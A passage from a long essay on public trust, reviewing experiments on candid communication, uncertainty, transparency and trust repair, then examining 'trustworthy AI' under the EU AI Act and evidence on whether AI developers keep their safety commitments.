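Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, compared a persuasive official message about Covid-19 vaccines with a balanced one. In April 2021 they recruited 2,928 unvaccinated British adults. One group read a shortened NHS page that called the vaccines safe and effective and encouraged people to have one. Another read a longer version that presented vaccination as a choice, gave trial results and the frequency of common side effects, included the fact that nobody knew how long immunity would last, and corrected rumours about fertility and DNA. Readers rated the producers of the two texts almost equally trustworthy, at 5.16 out of 7 for the persuasive version and 5.28 for the balanced one. The two groups' intentions to get vaccinated did not differ significantly either.

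A second experiment, with 1,034 adults, used texts about building a nuclear power station. This time readers trusted the producers of the balanced text more than those of the persuasive text (4.63 against 4.35, *d* = 0.20), but those who read the persuasive text were more supportive of the power station.

Prior beliefs help explain why the two results differ. In both experiments, people who doubted vaccines or nuclear power found the balanced text more trustworthy, whereas supporters saw little difference. Most people in the vaccine experiment already favoured vaccines, and the 14% with the most favourable views trusted the persuasive text slightly more. If the same holds for gene-edited crops, candour would help the crop agency most with the shoppers who are hardest to win over with advertising.

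The balanced texts differed from the persuasive ones in several ways, so the experiments cannot show which change mattered. Neither kind of text named its source, so readers were judging an anonymous writer, without the history people have with a real agency.

Vaccine-hesitant people often blame poor communication for their doubts. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 of them, and almost 35% said that messages from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of that group, about 91% said the communication was incomprehensible, and about 61% said it left out key information. However, people aren't always right about what changed their minds, and concealment is an easy reason to give afterwards.

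### Admitting uncertainty

Agencies also have to publish figures they are unsure of. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether agencies lose trust by saying so, in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531. The topics included unemployment, migration, global temperature and the number of tigers in India. In one text, an official report put British unemployment at 1,484,000. Some participants saw only this figure, others also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

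The table combines the four online experiments. Each figure is the *d* for a text that admitted uncertainty, compared with one that did not.

| How the text expressed uncertainty | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence in words | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Readers who saw a range became a little less sure of the number, which is reasonable, but thought no worse of the people who produced it. The verbal warning reduced trust more, perhaps because readers could not tell from "somewhat higher or lower" whether the possible error was trivial or enormous.

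In the BBC experiment, a news story from October 2019 reported that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and one version added "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers of that version noticed the uncertainty, but it had no significant effect on their trust in the figure or the statisticians. They already thought well of the statisticians, rating their trustworthiness at 5.28 out of 7 on average. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) got much the same result for Covid-19 statistics with 10,519 people. A range slightly reduced trust in the number and had no effect on trust in its source.

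It is less clear whether the effect depends on what people already believe. In the migration experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less but reacted to the stated uncertainty the same way as everyone else. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, argue that prior beliefs matter. They expected people to trust a source less for admitting uncertainty about evidence that fits their beliefs, and to mind less when the evidence contradicts those beliefs. If so, an opponent of gene editing might see the crop agency's doubts about a successful trial as honesty, while a supporter might see them as weakness.

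Stating uncertainty is candid only if the uncertainty is real. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, changed its web page on vaccines and autism. The old version said there was no link, which is the scientific consensus, and the new one emphasised that a link could not be ruled out. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes an online experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read the old version or the new one, or served as a control group. Those who read the new version thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to get vaccinated and trusted the CDC less. CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports that the effect was similar across political affiliations.

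These readers also became more worried about vaccines, so many of them apparently believed the new page. Their loss of trust therefore does not necessarily show that the public punishes misleading statements. Some may have trusted the CDC less because they inferred that it had recommended something dangerous for years. In that case, the agency had become less trustworthy, but they lowered their trust in it for a mistaken reason.

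### Opening up government

Candour concerns what an organisation says, whereas transparency also covers the records and results it lets outsiders see. Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of transparency on trust in government*, ran three experiments with 381 students in the Netherlands and three with 279 students in South Korea. Control groups saw no website. The other Dutch students visited web pages about a local government's policy on air pollution, and the other Korean students visited pages about their national government's policy on identity theft. Everyone then rated the government body's competence, benevolence and honesty on five-point scales.

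| What the website showed | Perceived competence, Netherlands | Perceived competence, South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Complete information on how officials reached a decision | No significant change | Down 0.93 |
| The good and bad sides of a policy | No significant change | Down 0.4 |
| Clear, up-to-date results that were poor | Lower than with good results, but not than in the control group | Down 1.06 |

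Good results did not raise the Korean students' opinion of their government's competence. None of the websites significantly changed how honest or benevolent students in either country thought the government was, although one might expect opening its records to make an organisation seem more honest.

The researchers suggest that Koreans, who they say are more accepting of hierarchy, may have been more disappointed to find that their government was fallible. But the two countries' experiments also involved different policies and levels of government, so culture is only one possible explanation. Some of the Korean comparisons involved only about fifty students. The Dutch result for poor outcomes is also weak, because the overall test for that experiment had a p-value of 0.158, well above the usual 0.05 threshold.

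Even if the Korean results are sound, they do not show that transparency failed, because people who learn that a policy is going badly should think less of the officials in charge of it. O'Neill worries that transparency may encourage deception, but in these experiments even honest disclosure lowered trust. Whether that drop was a bad outcome depends on how well the government was actually doing, which the experiments did not measure.

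On average, transparency has a small positive effect on trust. *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (2022) combined 436 effect sizes from 49 studies and found an average of 0.13. The effect was weaker when governments disclosed information online and when they disclosed how they made decisions. It also varied nonlinearly with how much they disclosed and how favourable the information was.

Ripamonti (2024), in *Essays on Transparency and Trust in Government*, reviewed the literature and found that observational studies often report a positive relationship between transparency and trust, but that the results vary with the research design. The observational results may partly reflect people calling a government open because they already trust it. Cucciniello et al. (2017), who reviewed research from 1990 to 2015, found that transparency was better at other things, such as reducing corruption,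 than at increasing trust. *Transparency and trust*, a report on three experiments, describes transparency as a "hygiene factor", which does not raise trust but can lower it if people are disappointed by how open the government is.

### What regulators disclose and how strict they are

Most of this research is about governments in general, but a few experiments concern regulators. Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues (2019), in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,546 people about the agencies that supervise financial markets, education and health care in the Netherlands. They tested how trust was affected by openness about a common dilemma, whether to punish an organisation that has broken the rules or give it another chance. Openness raised trust in two of the three agencies. Explaining the reasons for the decision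 had a larger effect only for the education inspectorate.

*Regulators as guardians of trust?* found that when regulators publish information about the companies they oversee, trust in the sector rises modestly and only under some conditions. Such disclosure is useful if the companies are complying with the rules, but a captured regulator could use it to make a bad industry look safe.

A regulator's strictness makes little difference to how much people trust it. A 2025 experiment with 5,765 people in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands and Norway varied how formal, punitive and accommodating a regulator was. According to a summary by IDP, a Brazilian university, the researchers expected a strict regulator to win more trust but found no overall effect. Only particularly rigid or punitive enforcement increased trust, and the increase was small. This is discouraging for the crop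 agency, because whether it enforces its rules against its largest payer is central to its trustworthiness. One possible reason for the result is that people can't tell from a short description whether severity was the right response. A harsh fine might protect shoppers, or it might be an overreaction to a paperwork error.

### Fair treatment and public participation

The American psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people judge authorities largely by how fairly the authorities treat them, even when a decision goes against them. His book *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) draws on interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents, 804 of whom answered questions again a year later. Residents who thought the police and courts had followed fair procedures tended to see them as more legitimate, and this perceived fairness mattered more than whether residents had got the result they wanted. Interviewing people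 twice helps to show whether their views on fairness shaped their views on legitimacy or the reverse, but people who already respected the police may also have remembered their treatment as fairer.

An experiment in Australia avoided this problem. In 2009 and 2010, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues, including Tyler, studied 60 police operations in Queensland in which officers stopped drivers for random breath tests. In half of the operations, chosen at random, officers followed a script, explaining why they were stopping people, inviting questions and thanking the driver. Drivers who heard the script had a better opinion of the encounter and, to a lesser extent, of the police in general. However, only about one in eight drivers returned the questionnaire. In a similar trial in Scotland, drivers in the experimental group were slightly less satisfied with how the police had treated them, and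 their general trust in the police did not change.

Fair treatment is valuable for its own sake, but a feeling of fairness is weak evidence that an authority is listening. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley showed this in a 1990 experiment that gave students a work target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and others not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

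Citizens' assemblies are a more serious form of participation, in which a randomly selected group hears evidence, discusses a question and makes recommendations. Most people never attend one, so Micha Germann, Sofie Marien and Lala Muradova studied how non-participants view them. In their survey experiment in Ireland, people tended to see decisions as more legitimate when an assembly had been involved than when politicians decided alone. Ireland is a favourable place to test this, because its assemblies had already preceded well-known referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion. Legitimacy also differs from trust, since someone can accept that a decision was properly made without relying on the government to carry it out.

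The evidence for participation is mixed over a longer period and across countries. *The E-Participation Paradox* links survey answers from 141,404 people in 65 countries between 2008 and 2020 to measures of how far each government let citizens take part online. More participation went with higher trust at first, but the relationship weakened as participation deepened and eventually became negative. These are correlations, and governments that are losing trust may be the most eager to consult people. Invitations to comment may also raise expectations that governments then disappoint. Many participants in *GM Nation?* suspected that ministers had already made up their minds, and such a suspicion could make people resent being consulted.

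### Losing trust and winning it back

People often say that trust is easier to lose than to win. The psychologist Paul Slovic tested this idea in 1993 by asking 103 American students to imagine living near a nuclear power station. They read 45 possible news items about it and rated how much each would raise or lower their trust in the station's managers. Bad news generally had a much larger effect than good news. The only good news with a strong effect was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the station down.

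Slovic called this the asymmetry principle. He suggested that bad events are more visible than good ones and carry more weight, and that people find sources of bad news more credible. He also suggested that distrust leads people to avoid the experiences that might correct it. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues cite similar findings by Kampen and colleagues, who concluded in 2006 that "trust comes on foot and goes away on horseback".

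Later tests found that the asymmetry is real but has limits. In a study published in 2004, Poortinga and Pidgeon asked 396 people in Britain about good and bad news on GM food. Bad news again had more effect overall, but people who favoured GM food did not show the same imbalance as those who opposed it or were undecided. Mathew White and Richard Eiser found in 2005 that the asymmetry applied to specific events, such as accidents, but not to general policies. Slovic's students were also predicting their own reactions, and his pairs of events were not equally important, since an accident at a nuclear power station is bigger news than a year without one.

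The asymmetry need not be irrational, because bad news is often better evidence. Suppose a trustworthy crop agency has a 1% chance of a serious scandal in any year and an untrustworthy one has a 20% chance. A shopper who starts at 50% and sees a year without scandal should become only slightly more confident:

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.80) = 0.55

After a year with a scandal, the shopper's estimate should fall much further:

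0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20) = 0.05

Each clean year multiplies the odds that the agency is trustworthy by 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24, so it would take about 14 clean years to return to 50%. A shopper who was still suspicious after ten years would be reasonable, unless something else showed that the agency had changed. Agreeing to Slovic's citizens' board would be stronger evidence of trustworthiness than another clean year, because untrustworthy managers would have much more to fear from the board than trustworthy ones.

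The effect of an apology also depends on the kind of failure. In 2004 Peter Kim and colleagues showed students a video of a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a client. An apology restored more trust than a denial when she was accused of not knowing the rules, but a denial worked better when she was accused of breaking them deliberately. This is probably because people accept that competent people sometimes make mistakes, whereas they see one deliberate deception as a sign of a dishonest character, so confessing to it does more harm. Dishonest organisations therefore have an incentive to deny wrongdoing. But in a second experiment, an apology worked better than a denial if evidence of guilt emerged later.

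Good conduct can also repair trust. Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow (2006) had people play a game in which they repeatedly decided whether to hand money to a partner, who at first kept it. When the partner then behaved well for several rounds, trust largely recovered. A promise to change sped up the recovery, but an apology did little. If the partner had also lied about what they would do, trust never fully returned, even after the same good behaviour. The game lasted less than an hour and players could see the partner's conduct in every round, so trust was much easier to repair than it would be for a food regulator after a scandal.

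### Substance or cues?

In these experiments, an organisation's actual conduct usually varies together with the cues that people associate with good conduct. The ideal test would vary them separately by having some people deal with a trustworthy crop agency and others with an untrustworthy one, and showing a certificate to half of each group. Comparing the groups would show how much trust depends on the agency's conduct and how much on the certificate.

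Experiments of this kind are rare in research on AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys and only 12.4% on survey experiments. In one study, Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023) showed 302 people in Switzerland descriptions of AI systems with and without a certification label. Participants were more willing to trust and use the labelled systems. They could not check whether those systems were any better, so a label would presumably have had the same effect on a bad system.

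Explanations of an AI system's decisions can work in the same way. In 2019 Malin Eiband and colleagues gave users of a nutrition app either real explanations of its recommendations or "placebic" ones, which sounded like explanations but contained no information. Both led to similar levels of trust. In 2020 Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani tested a deliberately bad system that used race and gender to recommend who should get bail. Most law students rejected it when the explanation mentioned race and gender, but most were willing to trust it when the explanation described its decisions accurately using other, related factors instead.

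People do take performance into account when they can see it. In a 2019 study by Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach, people predicted the results of speed dates with the help of a machine-learning model. Participants trusted the model more if the researchers had told them it was accurate. Once they could compare its predictions with the actual results, their trust also depended on how well it had done, as did the effect of the stated accuracy. Few people ever get such feedback on a crop agency or a system that screens loan applications, and those who do get it late.

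Cues of trustworthiness don't always raise trust. In *Latent transparency and trust in government*, researchers reminded American adults of their legal right to request government documents, or told them about public databases, without showing them any documents. The reminder of this right made no difference to trust in government agencies or slightly reduced it, though the researchers had expected people to value the mere possibility of access.

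Mentioning regulation also has mixed effects on trust. *Varieties of regulatory regimes and their effect on citizens’ trust in firms* (2023) found that people trusted a company less when it was governed by something other than traditional state regulation. But if they trusted the regulator, their trust in the company rose, even when the regulator relied on the company's pledges. Their trust in the company may therefore be misplaced if the regulator does not deserve their trust.

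Honest disclosure can reduce trust. In 13 experiments published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trusted others less if they disclosed that they had used AI in their work. Trust fell further if somebody else revealed it. AI users who kept quiet and were never found out kept the most trust, so whether disclosure is the better way to keep trust depends on how likely others are to find out.

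### From a text to an institution

Most of the experiments measured trust within minutes of people reading something. The effects could fade within days, or small effects could add up if an agency behaved the same way for years. The researchers also controlled everything participants read. Outside the experiments, a campaigner might point out what a reassuring leaflet left out, as happened with care.data, and readers who had been satisfied with the leaflet might then feel deceived.

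Leaving out this later exposure probably makes concealment look better than it is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that admitting a drawback lowers trust in the crop agency by 0.1 points on a seven-point scale, while hiding it lowers trust by a full point, but only if someone finds out. Hiding it would preserve more trust on average only if the chance of exposure were below 10%. Admitting the drawback could therefore lower trust slightly at first but preserve much more of it over ten years.

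The evidence is strongest for candour. Several large experiments on different subjects found that an organisation can usually describe drawbacks and give numerical ranges without losing much trust. The evidence that candour increases trust is weaker and comes mainly from sceptics and from Petersen's vaccine experiments. Results on transparency, strictness and participation vary too much for anyone to promise an agency that better conduct will make it more trusted. The studies of labels and explanations are few and small, but they give good reason to doubt that a rise in trust shows better conduct.

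To test whether trustworthy conduct leads to trust, researchers would need to change what an agency does and then track both its performance and the public's trust for years. Regulators could sometimes arrange this by introducing a reform in randomly chosen regions first. Food hygiene ratings offered a similar opportunity, since Wales has required restaurants to display their scores since 2013 while England still leaves it to the owner. Wales and England differ in other ways, but researchers could at least compare changes in trust in inspectors with changes in kitchen cleanliness.

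## What does "trustworthy AI" mean in law and policy?

A certification label can make people more willing to trust an AI system they cannot check, so it matters what the label certifies. Several governments and international bodies have officially defined "trustworthy AI", and the European Union has based a law on the term. Officials mostly use the term to describe products, although the competence and commitment that make an organisation trustworthy belong to the people who build and sell those products.

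### From guidelines to law

In 2018 the European Commission appointed a group of 52 experts on AI, and in April 2019 the group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) traces much of the reasoning behind the later AI Act to this document. The experts called AI trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust, both technically and socially, since well-meant systems can still do harm. They then set seven requirements: human control, safety and technical soundness, privacy and proper data handling, openness about how the system works, fair treatment without discrimination, benefit to society and the environment, and accountability.

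A developer can test some of these qualities in the product itself, for example by measuring how often the software fails. Accountability cannot be tested this way, because a person has to answer for what the software does. The experts recognised this and wrote that trustworthy AI also depends on the people and processes around the system. But the guidelines were voluntary, so companies were free to ignore any part of them.

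In a February 2020 White Paper, the European Commission named lack of trust as a main reason Europeans were slow to adopt AI, and promised an "ecosystem of trust". It published a draft of the AI Act in April 2021. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, describes long disagreements over the law's scope and enforcement before negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

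One purpose of the Act is to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", and another is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights (European Commission, *Article 1*). These purposes are compatible as long as the rules remove bad systems and people then use the good ones, but they conflict when an honest warning leads people to refuse a product, because the warning protects them but reduces uptake.

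Two other official documents, neither legally binding, use the word in a similar way. The OECD's 2019 principles for trustworthy AI cover inclusive growth, human rights and fairness, transparency, robustness and accountability, and are addressed to the organisations and people who build or run AI systems. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a risk management framework in 2023. It lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, such as being safe, secure, explainable and fair, and warns that an organisation may have to trade one against another. For instance, a more explainable model might be less accurate.

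### How the Act turns trustworthiness into duties

The AI Act gives companies specific duties that depend on how much harm a system could do, but it does not require anyone to prove that the system is trustworthy.

The European Commission describes four levels of risk under the EU's AI Act. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and the use of AI to read employees' emotions. It classes other uses as high-risk, among them software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Chatbots and deepfakes mainly require disclosure, so that people know they are dealing with a machine or looking at artificial content. Everything else, such as spam filters and video games, has no requirements under the Act. While preparing its proposal, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would fall into this last group.

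Most of the Act's detail concerns high-risk systems. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, must assess and reduce risks, use suitable data, keep logs, document the design, give clear information to the organisations that use the systems, allow for human oversight, and make the systems accurate, robust and secure.

Phrases such as "appropriate human oversight" are too vague for an engineer to test. European standards organisations are therefore writing technical standards that spell out what to do. If a provider follows an officially recognised standard, the authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. This gives the drafting committees a lot of influence over what "trustworthy" means in practice. Industry experts do much of the drafting because they have the knowledge and their employers can spare the time.

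Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which is the procedure for showing that the system meets the requirements. The rules are in the European Commission's *Article 43*. They differ by type of system:

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, policing and other sensitive uses, apart from biometrics | The provider alone |
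| Biometrics, such as facial recognition | The provider if it has fully applied recognised standards, and otherwise an outside body |
| Biometrics for police, immigration or asylum authorities, where an outside assessment is needed | A public authority |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under existing law |

The outside assessors are called notified bodies, and a provider that needs one can usually choose which. A company selling facial recognition may assess itself only if it applies the standards in full, but a company selling a hiring tool may do so whether or not any standards exist.

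*Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the relevant annex, shows what self-assessment involves. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its own technical documentation to check that the AI system meets the requirements, and verifies that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark, and enters the system in an EU database. It must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the system, but if the system continues to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

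The law relies on companies to check their own systems before sale and on national market surveillance authorities to catch poor checks afterwards. These authorities can demand documents, order corrections and take a system off the market. Providers must monitor how their systems perform and report serious incidents. Those that break the main high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The Commission can also require outside assessment for hiring and the other self-assessed uses, after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

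### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the EU postponed them.

| Rules | Start date | Do they apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Supporting staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025 | Yes, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Yes |
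| Disclosing chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Marking AI-generated content so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale | Yes |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| High-risk systems in sensitive areas such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | No |
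| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | No |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, explains that the rules were delayed because the technical standards and many of the national supervisory authorities were not ready on time. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reported in the summer that work on the standards was continuing. This is a fair reason to wait, since a company that assesses itself against undefined terms can reach almost any conclusion. But for now, makers of hiring tools are not obliged to assess them under the Act. Existing laws on discrimination and personal data still protect applicants.

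Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of a high-risk system before the rules start, it can keep selling the same model without an assessment as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but a private employer could in principle buy a tool in 2031 that was first sold in 2027 and that nobody has ever assessed. Software companies update their products constantly, so the scope of this exemption will depend largely on which updates officials count as significant.

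### Is an acceptable risk the same as trustworthiness?

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the EU AI Act confuses trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. The 2021 draft they studied would have banned AI with "unacceptable" risks and required providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risks to an acceptable level. The final Act keeps this test. A system therefore counts as trustworthy for legal purposes when somebody has judged its risks to be acceptable.

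Their main objection is that the Act leaves that judgement mainly to the provider, which profits from selling the system, and that the draft gave no defined role to the people the system would be used to assess. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 4% of qualified applicants. Engineers can measure that rate, but they can't determine by measurement whether it is acceptable. The provider might accept it because human recruiters wrongly reject more, while applicants might object, especially if most of those wrongly rejected have a disability.

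Laux and colleagues also doubt that experts' approval will produce public trust. They screened 541 papers on trust and AI in the public sector and kept 71. Nine of the empirical papers dealt directly with what leads citizens to trust institutions that use AI, and none of the nine had participants from the EU. In one of them, Naomi Aoki found that people in Japan trusted a government chatbot less on parental support than on sorting waste. Neither use would be high-risk under the Act, so rules based on risk would miss a difference that mattered to the people using the service. *The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and trust* (Solaiman, 2025) reports similar criticism from healthcare, where trust depends on relationships between patients and those who treat them.

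Another objection, from Laux and his co-authors, is that it makes little sense to call a complex system trustworthy before anyone has used it. They think an institution becomes and stays trustworthy through repeated checks, explanations and corrections. They also worry about notified bodies, which charge fees to companies that can choose among them and so have the same conflict of interest that Enron's auditor had.

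The final Act addresses some of these criticisms. Negotiators added a right to complain to a market surveillance authority, a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, and a duty on public bodies to assess the effect on people's rights before using such a system. The draft already required monitoring after sale, so it was always a little overstated to say that the Act treats trustworthiness as a one-off label. The criticism about who decides what is acceptable still holds. An applicant can complain about a rejection, but has no say in whether a system with a 4% error rate was accurate enough to be sold.

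The best defence of the Act is that regulators can only certify tools against requirements they can specify. If the law simply required hiring tools to be trustworthy, companies would not know what to build, and two inspectors could reach opposite verdicts on the same tool, leaving a court no basis for preferring either. Error rates, logs and documents are narrower than trustworthiness, but an inspector can examine them. A driving test likewise screens out people who cannot control a car, even though it cannot show whether those who pass will be considerate drivers for decades.

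*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes risk as the basis on which the Act assigns "proxies of trustworthiness", and the CE mark as a rule of thumb whose accuracy human regulators oversee. On this reading, the Act's drafters needed a substitute for trustworthiness that officials could work with, and they could use acceptable risk without believing that the two were the same.

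This defence justifies narrow tests, but it doesn't justify calling whatever passes them "trustworthy". A driving licence, for example, doesn't certify good character. The defence also doesn't explain why the tests should focus on the product, because regulators can specify some facts about people and companies too. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has criteria for whether senior managers in finance are "fit and proper", including their honesty and past conduct. Such checks are possible, though they don't catch every fraud. The AI Act does this to a limited extent by requiring a quality management system with named responsibilities and procedures for reporting incidents, but a provider can have all of these on paper and still ignore them.

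### Can a product be trustworthy?

Some critics object to the phrase "trustworthy AI" no matter how well AI is tested. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that wrote the 2019 guidelines, called the idea "conceptual nonsense" when they came out, arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He regarded the phrase as a marketing story that suited industry. He also pointed out that robust AI can help an untrustworthy company or government do wrong more effectively than unreliable AI can.

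The ethicist Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that AI has no goodwill and cannot take responsibility, so it fails any account of trust that requires either. It can satisfy an account that treats trust as a calculation about how someone will behave, but Ryan thinks this describes only reliance. He also worries that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from those who develop and use it. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in 2018 that nobody should trust AI, because trust is a relationship between peers, and that companies should instead have to account for how they build and run their systems.

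The usual reply is that "trustworthy" can also mean that something works as it should. People call a ladder or a set of scales trustworthy in this sense, without imagining that it cares about them. In *The trustification of AI*, Bareis quotes a similar engineering definition of reliability from Philip Nickel and colleagues: the probability that an item "will perform its required function under given conditions for a stated time interval". AI can clearly be trustworthy in this sense, and a law can set out how to test it. *Keep Trusting* notes that there is still no consensus on what makes an AI system trustworthy, but people can use a word usefully before they agree on its definition.

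The reply works as long as everyone keeps to the thin sense, but policymakers have a reason to go beyond it. The Commission wants the word "trustworthy" to persuade people to adopt AI. Telling people "you can trust this" would persuade more of them than "this software performed its function in 97% of tests", and it also suggests that someone honest vouches for the software. The simplest way to avoid the confusion would be to call a system "reliable" or "compliant" and keep "trustworthy" for the people and organisations responsible for it. This new wording would not require any change to the Act's duties.

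Bareis complains that the EU's documents never define trust. They label the whole assessment system "trustworthy", so the reasoning becomes circular, and AI seems to be trustworthy because the EU has regulated it. Bareis still wants to keep trust in the discussion rather than return to engineering. People experience AI as something that talks or decides, almost like another person, and their trust also depends on the companies that supply it, the regulators who oversee it and the stories they have heard about it. A test of the software leaves out most of these. This account of why people trust AI is persuasive, but it makes it even harder for regulators to specify what to check.

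*Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026) makes a related point about "displaced trust". The Act promotes trustworthy AI but sets no explicit goal for people's trust in each other or in institutions. People can misplace trust by moving it from the seller to the product. For example, an employer who would normally ask about a supplier's reputation may not ask if the product has a CE mark.

### A hiring tool that passes its assessment

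Imagine that in 2028 a company starts selling software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. This is a high-risk use, and the company assesses the software itself. In tests on 20,000 old applications, it shortlists 30% of the men and 29% of the women. The documentation is complete, recruiters can overrule the rankings, and the quality manual explains how staff should handle complaints. The company signs the declaration and adds the CE mark.

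Over the next year, 40 employers complain that the software ranks people with gaps in their work history near the bottom, even when they are well qualified. Many of these applicants were ill or looking after children during those gaps. The company's managers record the complaints as user error, leave them out of the monitoring reports, and tell new customers that nobody has complained.

If the company tested honestly, the assessment is reasonable evidence that the software was reliable on the matters tested, which is trustworthiness in the thin sense. The quality manual is some evidence that the company is competent, because it shows that the company at least knows what it ought to do. Nobody has checked whether the company is committed to doing it. The company was the only assessor, and it did the assessment before the complaints that it later hid.

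The concealment is probably illegal. Providers must monitor their systems, correct faults and report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which could cover unlawful discrimination. But this legal duty doesn't help a buyer tell which providers are honest. Every provider must complete the assessment to sell a high-risk system lawfully, unless the exception for older systems applies. If 98% of honest providers and 95% of dishonest ones complete it, an employer who starts out 50% confident that a provider is honest should be about 51% confident after seeing the mark.

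An outside assessor might have thought to test for gaps in work history, and would have had less reason to overlook a bad result. But even a good assessor could not have found complaints that nobody had made yet, so the company's honesty can be judged only by what happens after the sale. Rejected applicants seldom learn why they were rejected, and each employer knows only about its own complaint. The European Commission has set up an online tool for complaints and another for whistleblowers. The whistleblower tool may be more useful here because the company's staff know about all 40 complaints.

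Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain a provider's documents. Under the European Union's Omnibus, they request these through the market surveillance authority. In this case the file would look fine, because the managers kept the complaints out of it. But the employers still have their own copies of the complaints, so an inspector could discover the problem by asking them.

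## What evidence is there that AI developers deserve trust?

An employer learns very little about a company's honesty from the CE mark on its hiring tool. Outsiders know more about the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. These companies have signed public pledges, published safety policies and let a few outsiders examine their work, and several new laws apply to them. Polls suggest that most Americans have little trust in the people who run these companies. Asking how easily an untrustworthy company could have produced each piece of evidence helps to judge whether that distrust is justified.

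### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. The commitments included having outsiders test their models for dangerous behaviour and protecting their model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief could use to run a copy of the model. Nine more companies joined later.

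*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, scores the 16 companies that made these commitments on what they had publicly disclosed, using specific criteria for each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

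A company scored zero if it had published nothing that met the criteria, so a zero does not show that its weights were unprotected. Companies have a good reason not to reveal their security measures to potential attackers, but a company with no such measures would also publish nothing and score zero. Wang and her colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they are meeting each commitment in a form others can verify.

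The White House commitments set no penalty for companies that broke them. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive practices in the United States, could in theory act against a company that knowingly broke a public promise, but it would struggle to do so with promises as vague as most of these.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework defining the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks that twelve companies had published, using 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice from each of the twelve would have scored 52%, which means much of the shortfall came from companies not doing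 what a competitor already did.

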